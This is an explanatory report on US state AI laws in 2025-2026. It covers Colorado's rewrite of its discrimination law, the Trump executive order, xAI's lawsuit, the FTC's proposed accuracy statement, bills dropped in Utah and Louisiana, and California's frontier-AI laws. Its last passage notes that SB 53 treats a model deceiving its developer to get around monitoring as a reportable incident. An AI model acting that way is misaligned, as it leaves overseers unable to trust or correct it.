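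Legislators had almost two years to change the law before it was due to start on 1 February 2026, but they did not agree on any changes. Instead, in a special session in August 2025, they moved the start date to 30 June 2026 and left the rest of the law largely intact, according to a later update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). The delay came more than three months before the White House criticized the law.

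### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he wrote that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

The criticism is partly fair. If a lender's system accurately predicts who will repay a loan but approves fewer applicants from one ethnic group, a lender worried about liability might adjust the scores to narrow the gap, which might make them less accurate. But the Colorado law covered only unlawful treatment or impact, and the word "unlawful" comes just before the phrase Trump quoted. Under ordinary discrimination law, a company can often defend unequal results by showing that its method serves a real business need, so accurate scores would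 not necessarily have broken the law.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The task force could argue that a state law interfered with interstate commerce, was preempted by existing federal regulations, or was otherwise unlawful.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The FTC had the same 90 days to explain when federal consumer protection law preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws, but not otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI.

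The order bound only federal officials, so it did not change Colorado's law. Press coverage made it sound stronger. Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025) described an order "to block states from enforcing their own AI laws". The Colorado General Assembly's briefing *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order singled out Senate Bill 24-205 and described a January webinar in which experts had explained the order to state legislators and their staff. Colorado's legislators therefore knew that the White House had named their law.

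### The March draft, xAI's lawsuit and the enforcement freeze

A working group on the law released a draft replacement on 17 March 2026. No bill had followed by 9 April, when xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), xAI made six claims under the First Amendment and the Constitution's commerce, due process and equal protection clauses. The company argued that the state was trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (quoted in Mealey's, *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, 2026).

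That claim overstated the law's reach. Under the 2024 law, an ordinary chatbot whose usage policy banned discriminatory or harmful content counted as high-risk only if it helped make a consequential decision. The duty of care would have applied to Grok, xAI's chatbot, mainly where the company offered it for purposes such as screening job applicants. xAI could fairly reply that many businesses use the same underlying model for many purposes, and that a developer might change it for everyone as a precaution.

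The law firm Proskauer wrote in *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) that the suit partly reflected growing concern that the legislature might not amend or postpone the law before 30 June.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and other traits, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). One provision it challenged exempted AI systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon saying that states may not make companies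 "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The exemption was narrower than her remark suggests because it covered outreach, not the final choice among applicants. But recruiting by race can also raise constitutional questions, and no judge ruled on the point.

This appears to have been the first federal attempt since the order to strike down a state AI law, though the new task force may not have been behind it. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force and its complaint did not mention effects on other states, although interstate commerce was the first ground listed in the order. The firm still thought the intervention could well have come from Trump's directive. The Commerce Department had missed its March deadline for the list of onerous laws.

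On the same afternoon that the Justice Department moved to join, Weiser and xAI jointly asked the court to put the case on hold, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the law. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted both requests, suspended the deadlines and canceled a June conference (Cole, *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) dates the court's order to 27 April and calls it a temporary restraining order. A judge normally issues a contested restraining order only after deciding that the challenger has a good chance of winning, but Weiser had agreed to this one, so it is little evidence of whether the law was constitutional.

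Weiser also had less reason to fight than most attorneys general in this position. According to Jenner & Block, he was already skeptical of the act. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that he later confirmed he would not enforce the original law over the summer.

### What the replacement changed

Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May. It passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a bill tracker, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez, who had sponsored the law it replaced, also sponsored this bill. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support from both parties and says legislators had been working on revisions since 2024.

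The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning tools that process personal data and materially influence a consequential decision. The table compares it with the 2024 law.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination laws apply |
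| Risk program | Required for deployers | None; companies keep compliance records for three years |
| Impact assessments | At least once a year, and after major changes | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice before a decision | Given directly to the person where possible, with a description of the system | A prominent public posting is enough |
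| Notice after a bad outcome | Main reasons for the decision, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, the tool's role in the decision; details of the data on request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Small firms | Under 50 employees: exempt from risk programs and assessments if they meet certain conditions | No exemption |
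| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only; 60 days to fix most violations, until 2030 |
| Safe harbor | A presumption of reasonable care, and a defense tied to NIST's framework or a similar one | None |

The biggest change is who has to look for discrimination. Under the 2024 law, an employer with a biased scoring tool would have had to examine it every year, even if no one had complained. Under the 2026 law, the employer has to tell a rejected applicant that the tool played a part, and the applicant can then ask for a person to review the decision. A single applicant cannot easily see that a tool gives a whole group lower scores, so some bias that an annual assessment would have caught will probably go unnoticed.

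The new law also leaves out more businesses. Most of it does not apply to hospitals and other organizations subject to the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. The 2024 law gave them a narrower exemption. Colorado also removed legal services from the list of covered decisions and dropped a separate duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI system.

In a few respects the 2026 law is stricter. It covers small firms, although with lighter duties, and protects people from other states who apply for opportunities in Colorado. A human reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, and must not simply accept the tool's output. The law also voids contract terms that make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of such tools. Holland & Knight (2026) told clients to check their contracts for these terms immediately.

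Accounts of the new law disagree about whether any safe harbor survives. The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* contains none that rewards a company for following a voluntary framework. It does not mention NIST, and two provisions state that complying with the act is not a defense to a violation of other laws. The confusion may come from provisions that treat some companies as already compliant. For example, an insurer that follows Colorado's existing rules on algorithms meets the act's requirements for its insurance business, and a lender can use its federal credit notice if it covers what the act requires. These provisions avoid duplicate paperwork under binding rules. Companies also get 60 days to fix violations whether or not they follow any standard, but they can lose that protection by violating the law knowingly or repeatedly.

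By 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, Weiser's office must adopt rules on the notices and on people's rights to correction and human review. It may also clarify when a tool "materially influences" a decision, which will determine how many companies the law covers. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee's time. Because individuals cannot sue under the act, this small budget may limit enforcement more than the law's wording does.

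In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) described xAI's lawsuit as still pending after the repeal and warned that it could delay the new law. But the complaint challenged a duty that no longer exists, so xAI would probably need new arguments to stop the replacement.

### Why Colorado rewrote the law

State politics explain most of the rewrite. Polis asked for changes in 2024, the technology industry warned that companies would avoid the state, and legislators had already postponed the law once before Trump signed the order. The working group's draft came out more than three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot have prompted it.

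The order itself could have influenced the draft, since Trump signed it three months earlier. The legislature removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption, which the Justice Department later attacked. These changes match Trump's complaints well. The match is suggestive, but businesses that disliked the law had just as much reason to want the duty removed, so it does not show whose objection mattered. The legislature also dropped annual assessments and risk programs, which Trump had not mentioned. Both would have cost companies money every year, so their removal fits the business explanation better.

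Colorado's replacement law kept disclosure requirements from the original and consists mostly of them. The order had told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, so a legislature trying to satisfy the White House would have had reason to be more careful about such requirements. Federal officials were still unhappy with the law in July.

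Party loyalty does not explain much either. Polis and Rodriguez are Democrats, and given the pattern Miras found, we would expect more lawmaking from a Democratic state under Trump. Defying Trump over discrimination would have been a natural way for Colorado's leaders to please their voters. They narrowed the law anyway, which suggests that they had their own doubts about it.

The lawsuit probably affected the timing. More than two weeks before Polis signed the new law, the suit led Weiser to agree not to enforce the old one. Legislators introduced the replacement a week after the Justice Department joined the case and passed it within nine days. They had other reasons to act quickly, because the session was about to end and the old law would have taken effect on 30 June. Without the lawsuit, however, they might have postponed the old law again, as they had in 2025. The suit may also have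 made supporters of the 2024 law more willing to compromise, since a court might have struck it down entirely, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Federal pressure therefore seems to have sped up a retreat that had already begun. Of the federal actions, a lawsuit had the clearest effect. There is little sign that the order's criticism alone changed the law's content.

### The FTC's proposed policy statement

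The court claims against Colorado rested on the Constitution. Nobody had yet explained which federal statute might preempt a state law on AI discrimination. The order had assigned that task to the FTC, which published its answer on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the FTC's theory of how AI companies can deceive customers. Customers expect AI systems to try to give accurate answers that serve the user's purpose, because AI companies have told them so, explicitly or by implication. A company that secretly steers answers toward some other goal therefore misleads its customers. Under this theory, ordinary mistakes, such as facts a model makes up because of technical limits, are not deceptive.

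Trying to obey a state law does not excuse a company's deception, so a state law that requires deception conflicts with Section 5 of the FTC Act. In its press release, the FTC (2026) argued that federal law implicitly overrides such a state law wherever the two conflict, and gave Colorado's AI act as its example.

Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law at the center of the FTC's complaint. But the FTC also objects to the replacement. In an extract from its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the agency names Colorado's "recently revised" act as a reason a company might alter its system's output. The FTC worries that developers could be liable for discrimination their customers cause. This concern is only partly accurate, because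 the 2026 law makes a developer liable only when a customer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, marketed or agreed to.

In the earlier lending example, the lender bought scores that were supposed to predict repayment. If the software developer adjusts them to narrow the gap between ethnic groups without telling the lender, the lender is not getting what it paid for, and under this theory the FTC could call that deceptive. If the developer clearly tells the lender about the adjustment, there is no deception. The FTC accepts this, but it wants disclosures that customers will notice, and a line buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

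That exception considerably weakens the preemption argument. A developer could obey both Section 5 and the state law by adjusting the scores and disclosing the adjustment. Colorado's 2026 law encourages such disclosure by requiring developers to notify business customers of updates likely to materially affect a tool's output. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could instead argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purposes of federal law because it gives developers a reason to make changes that are hard to disclose fully.

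The 2026 law requires notices, records, corrections and human review, but it does not order companies to change an AI tool's output. It leaves discrimination to older statutes that cover employers and landlords whether or not they use AI. If the FTC's argument worked against this law, it would probably also work against much of ordinary state discrimination law.

### The objections, and whether the statement is final

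The FTC took comments until 31 July. The privacy group EPIC (2026) urged the agency to withdraw the statement, arguing that the FTC had not shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone and had no authority to preempt the states. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups also asked the FTC to withdraw it.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the FTC's assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The objection holds when a model underrates applicants from one group because it learned from poor data about them, since correcting that error would make the scores both fairer and more accurate. In other cases the two goals do conflict, and then the FTC's concern about undisclosed changes is reasonable.

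A joint comment published by EFF (2026) argued on free speech grounds that the FTC would become the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. It also argued that a vague policy with an openly political origin invites "jawboning", or informal pressure from officials on companies to change what they say. Arnold & Porter expects companies to raise similar arguments, because terms such as "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" have no clear definition. The FTC would probably answer that it is targeting misleading sales claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

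Some comments were open to federal action. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the foreign policy think tank FDD, argued that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. Arnold & Porter thinks some companies may welcome the statement as a new argument against differing state rules, although it also leaves them unsure which government to obey until a court tests that argument.

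At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would not preempt Colorado's law by itself, because it would be a policy statement. The FTC or a company would have to persuade a court that Section 5 displaces the state law.

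The headline of PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) therefore overstates the FTC's power. The statement could still put pressure on Colorado indirectly. A company that adjusts its software to avoid discrimination claims there might worry about a federal investigation and ask legislators to change the law. So far, lawyers have not told their clients to ignore the state's law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) advises companies with customers in Colorado to start planning for compliance soon.

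## AI bills dropped in Utah and Louisiana in 2026

In Utah and Louisiana, which Republicans control, federal pressure reached legislators while they were still considering their AI bills. Colorado, by contrast, rewrote an AI law it had already passed, largely for its own reasons. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah legislative leader that it opposed an AI safety bill, and the state House never voted on it. In March, Louisiana legislators withdrew seven AI bills amid warnings that the state could lose federal broadband money. Neither Utah nor Louisiana faced a lawsuit or a binding federal rule on AI.

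### What Utah's bill required

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, sponsored HB 286, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026). The bill covered companies that had used at least 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train a model. Most of its duties fell on those that also had at least $500 million in annual revenue.

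These large companies would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The bill defined these as risks that a model would help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A company whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan. According to *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, most AI companies had already volunteered to write safety plans, so the bill would have made that commitment mandatory.

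The bill would have required companies to report safety incidents to the state's AI office within 15 days, or to the police or another safety agency within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill would also have protected employees who reported safety problems.

One clause of the bill would have let the AI office accept other ways of complying if the federal government issued equivalent or stricter reporting requirements "or guidance documents." A voluntary federal document could therefore have replaced part of the state's reporting system, but the White House still opposed the bill.

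### The memo and the House's decision

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 on 27 January by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which deals with state and local governments, sent a memo to the state Senate's majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr. In that one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House, 2026), the office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." The memo did not cite a law, propose an amendment or threaten a penalty.

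Axios' *Scoop* reports that officials had already spoken privately with Fiefia several times over two weeks, urging him not to move the bill forward. A source who described the conversations told Axios that the administration had not suggested any change that would make the bill acceptable.

The House set HB 286 aside a few days after the memo, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which leaves it on the calendar without a vote. The session ended on 6 March, and the House filed the bill with those that had not passed, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2026). Some later accounts say the bill died in the Senate, but it never reached the Senate.

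The memo cannot have caused the whole delay, because the bill had been stuck in the House since the beginning of February, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). But the private conversations started around then, and Fiefia later said the memo did not greatly surprise him because he had been hearing the administration's concerns. House Speaker Mike Schultz then told reporters that he understood those concerns and that the House would keep studying the bill. White House opposition probably stopped HB 286, though the conversations may have mattered as much as the memo.

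### The arguments over the memo

The administration has defended its approach in general terms. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argues that companies need one national framework instead of a patchwork of state rules. An unnamed White House official told NPR that the White House had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not comment on the memo. Another official called the contacts with state legislators routine coordination, according to a PYMNTS summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

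The point about children is fair only in a narrow sense. HB 286 combined child protection with rules on catastrophic risk. Officials could have asked Fiefia to drop the catastrophic risk rules but, if Axios's source is right, never did.

Utah's leaders talked about national security. In *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026), Schultz objects to state law "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told KUER that the White House had raised the same concern, but he did not explain it when asked. Schultz's description does not match the bill, which put duties on companies, excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and let companies redact information to protect national security. Still, a state office would have received regular reports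 about risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and federal officials could reasonably want to handle that information themselves.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that security was the real motive. He told NPR, as KUER reported, that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had pushed to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China, which Toscano considered far riskier than Fiefia's bill. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who lost children to online harms, complained that the White House had offered no specific objection.

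Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, said in Washington that "regulation should be left to the states." He distinguished companies developing models to compete with China from companies selling sexualized chatbots to children, and promised to act against the chatbot companies. His remarks supported the child protection half of HB 286 more clearly than the other half. The bill never reached him to sign or veto.

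On 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to President Trump. In their letter, quoted in Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, they said they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon AI bills, and warned that freezing state policymaking would "risk infringing on states' rights". They also cited the child safety exemption in Trump's December 2025 executive order. That exemption limited the federal legislation Trump had asked his advisers to draft, but did not stop officials from opposing a state bill. HB 286 died three days after the letter.

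### The broadband money

The same executive order contained a financial threat. In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which provides $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. A formula sets each state's share, based mainly on how many of its locations lack service. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that ran the drone privacy talks, approves the states' spending plans.

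In June 2025 NTIA made states choose their internet providers again under rules that lowered costs and favored fiber less. It also withdrew approval for other uses of the broadband funding, such as digital skills training. These changes left about $21 billion in "non-deployment funds," money that states did not need for building networks.

NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Louisiana Overview* (2026) lists the state's allocation as $1.356 billion and the cost of its building plan as $499 million, which leaves $857 million. The executive order told the Commerce Department to issue a policy notice making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this leftover money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." This provision did not put the building money at risk. Louisiana had begun paying that money out by February, according to *Claiming Another First, Louisiana Disburses $43 Million in BEAD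 Funds* (2026).

The threat also concerned laws, so a state could lose nothing under the order just by debating a bill.

### The list of "onerous" laws

Section 4 of the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, when the broadband notice was also due. Some secondary pages treat the list as finished. For example, AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives 11 March as the list's publication date and names Colorado's and California's laws as entries.

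Statements by Commerce officials contradict the claim that the department released its report in March. On 6 March NTIA postponed its guidance on the leftover money, including which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On 30 June the agency's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that there was still "no final decision" on the AI notice and that "the report will comply with the law," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Her use of the future tense implies that the department had not yet released the report.

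In early September NTIA directed part of the $21 billion to homes and businesses that earlier bidding had missed. StateScoop reported that the notice did not settle how states could spend money on anything besides building networks. An agency spokesperson said further guidance was not coming right away (Broadband Breakfast, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). So the broadband condition did not exist in September, six months after the deadline. The Commerce Department had very probably not published the list either, although its officials' later statements were mostly about the broadband notice. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state.

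### Legal objections to the condition

*The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) is the fullest legal critique. McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, but bases the argument mainly on the statute's wording.

Under the BEAD statute, NTIA must decide whether a state's proposed use of the money is in the public interest and serves the law's purposes. The administration appears to reason that AI applications create demand for fast connections, so state laws that hold back AI make the new networks less valuable. McGrail replies that NTIA may judge only the spending plan, not the state's other laws. The formula also weakens the administration's case, because money a state fails to use must go to other states under the same formula. And if NTIA could consider everything that runs on a network, it could also deny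 money to states with strict cryptocurrency rules.

Even if the statute is ambiguous, the Supreme Court requires Congress to state grant conditions "unambiguously" so that states know what they are accepting, and the BEAD law never mentions AI. Congress also considered linking the two and decided against it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025), a statement by the committee's senior Democrat, describes a proposal to use BEAD money to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause on state AI regulation from the budget bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

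An argument that the condition coerces states would probably fail. The Supreme Court has struck down a funding condition that threatened more than 10 percent of a state's budget, and McGrail estimates that the leftover broadband money is at most about 3 percent of a state's budget. Louisiana's $857 million is about 1.6 percent of the $53.4 billion the state budgeted for 2026–27.

The bigger difficulty for states is getting a court to consider any of this. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the usual law on challenging agency decisions, and told the one court that hears such cases to uphold them unless there was corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could argue that this protection doesn't cover decisions that exceed NTIA's authority under the statute, but the Supreme Court has recently allowed that kind of argument only in narrow circumstances. While NTIA delays its notice,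 a state may have no decision to challenge.

### Louisiana's withdrawn bills

Louisiana's session opened on 9 March, and legislators had filed at least 23 AI bills, according to The Center Square (2026), a news service. By the end of the month six legislators had confirmed that they were shelving seven of them, as reported in Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). The shelved bills would have:

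- limited insurers' use of AI in decisions about health coverage
- limited the use of AI in medical treatment
- required employers to disclose AI in employment decisions
- banned AI copies of a person's identity or artistic work without permission
- limited how chatbots interact with children

Jay Luneau, a Democratic senator, dropped the health insurance bill because of concern that it "could jeopardize some funding with the state of Louisiana." Vincent Cox, a Republican representative, withdrew the bills on employers and on artists' voices and likenesses. He said he liked them, but "rural Louisiana needs that broadband money."

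The warning reached legislators mostly through state officials. Cox and others said the office of Governor Jeff Landry, a Republican, had asked them to withdraw their bills. Landry's spokesperson declined to confirm this. Senate President Cameron Henry spoke twice by phone with the White House about AI legislation and, according to the radio station ALT 92.3, gave it a list of the bills. An official at the state's economic development agency described the threat publicly, as did the Pelican Institute, a conservative think tank close to Landry that opposed state AI regulation regardless of the threat.

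Business opposition is another possible explanation, at least for Luneau's bill. Before he dropped it, The Center Square reported that the Louisiana Association of Business and Industry had warned senators the bill would create "unnecessary compliance burdens" and that Luneau had promised to amend it. But the association's memo also cited the executive order and the broadband money. The order gave the bill's opponents a new argument, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of their opposition.

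Legislators probably gave up more than the administration would have demanded. NTIA's chief of staff had said in February that the agency wanted to target "big laws really impacting the development of AI", and only in a "handful" of states. A rule about telling job applicants that an employer uses AI does not come close to fitting that description. The White House had also said it would not target laws that protect children, but one of the shelved bills concerned children and chatbots. With no published list, nobody in Louisiana could check whether a bill was safe.

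In those conditions, a small risk is enough to stop a bill. If a legislator thought a bill had a 10 percent chance of costing the state its $857 million, the expected loss would be about $86 million, and few sponsors could show that a disclosure rule was worth that much.

### AI laws that did pass

Louisiana continued to legislate on AI. The Louisiana House of Representatives' *Session Wrap* (2026) lists six AI measures that completed the legislative process. One extends the state's crime of unlawful deepfakes, and two ban the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. Another requires health care providers to tell patients when they record a visit for AI transcription. The last two require disclosure of AI in certain political ads and campaign calls. Landry also signed a general data privacy law on 29 May, according to Lee, Loring and colleagues' *Louisiana Becomes the Twenty-Second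 Privacy State* (2026).

The transcription law suggests that a bill could survive if its sponsor kept pursuing it, since the law regulates business use of AI and does not concern children. It also costs little to comply with and does not regulate how developers build models.

Utah's record is less clear. As Schultz had promised, the House passed a second Fiefia bill, which required companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* reports that the legislature passed none of the session's bills aimed at regulating AI. Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* lists one AI bill, HB 276, as enacted, though the site is wrong about the status of HB 286. The companion chatbot bill apparently died in the Senate, for unclear reasons.

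### Party authority and fear of losing money

Utah's legislative leaders cited the administration's views and national security as their reasons, and the memo did not mention money. The executive order's threat applied to Utah too, so some members may have had it in mind, but deference to a president of their own party explains the public record better. The White House needed to persuade only the few leaders who controlled the calendar, and the session had three weeks left.

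The evidence from Louisiana is more mixed. Cox cited the money, but his own party's governor had also asked him to withdraw his bill. Luneau's case is better evidence that the money mattered because, as a Democrat, he had no reason to defer to Trump. But unlike Cox, he faced organized business opposition.

Democratic-led California had made a similar retreat in June 2025, when Assembly member Tasha Boerner, a Democrat, dropped a bill that would have made internet providers offer a $15 plan. NTIA had indicated that companies in the BEAD program would have to be exempt, and Boerner blamed its new rules for creating "too much legal uncertainty" and putting $1.86 billion at risk (Broadband Breakfast, *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*, 2026).

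Party loyalty cannot explain Boerner's decision, so the case is good evidence that the threat of losing broadband money can work without it. But California faced a more definite threat than Louisiana did. NTIA, which runs the program, had already rewritten its rules, and the price of internet service is plainly related to a broadband grant. Louisiana backed down because of a condition that NTIA had not yet written, on a subject the BEAD law doesn't mention.

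Missouri state senator Joe Nicola, a Republican, had a bill to ensure that a person or company was always liable for harm caused by AI. In April 2026, colleagues warned that it could cost the state $900 million in leftover broadband money. Nicola said he would ask the White House for feedback to ease the opposition.

Opposing the White House does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In the June primary for a state Senate seat, he beat the sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Many things besides AI affect a local race, but he will be in the Senate when the legislature next meets.

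## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The safety rules that the White House opposed in Utah were already law in California. Utah's HB 286 used the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same incident-reporting deadlines as California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Democrats run all three states. The laws grew out of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Illinois has brought back one of that bill's main requirements, a yearly outside audit.

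### From voluntary promises to SB 1047

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a note by the law firm Akin, reports that eight more signed that September. Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, 2024). The companies agreed to test their products internally and externally before release, guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. The Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out that some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies.

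In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the number. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that most state bills on frontier AI still take their threshold from the order.

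State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 went well beyond the commitments. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. According to the National Law Review, it also covered modified versions of existing models if the modification took more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. Before training, a developer would have had to publish how it would test for the risk of "critical harm" and when it would shut the model down completely. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required an annual independent audit from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities.

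According to the law firm Pillsbury, the maximum penalty is 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its focus on model size (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to the most basic functions of large systems, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

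Newsom wanted rules based on evidence. He listed the national security guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, was developing, along with risk studies by his own agencies, as work that could inform later rules. The guidance probably did not cause the veto, because it was unfinished, the industry had fought the bill hard, and OpenAI had warned that the bill would drive people out of the state. Newsom also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Still, the prospect of federal guidance gave him another argument for waiting.

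### The lighter law California passed in 2025

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on how to regulate these models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, came out on 17 June 2025. According to CSIS, it presented transparency as the key to better safety research and proposed independent expert testing and whistleblower protections. Wiener amended his existing bill, SB 53, to carry out the recommendations. A California Assembly committee analysis described the new version as "much narrower than its predecessor".

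The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same figure of 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning as well as the original training. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the bill defines in the same terms as Utah's. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state summaries of the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months.

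Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the companies with the main duties.

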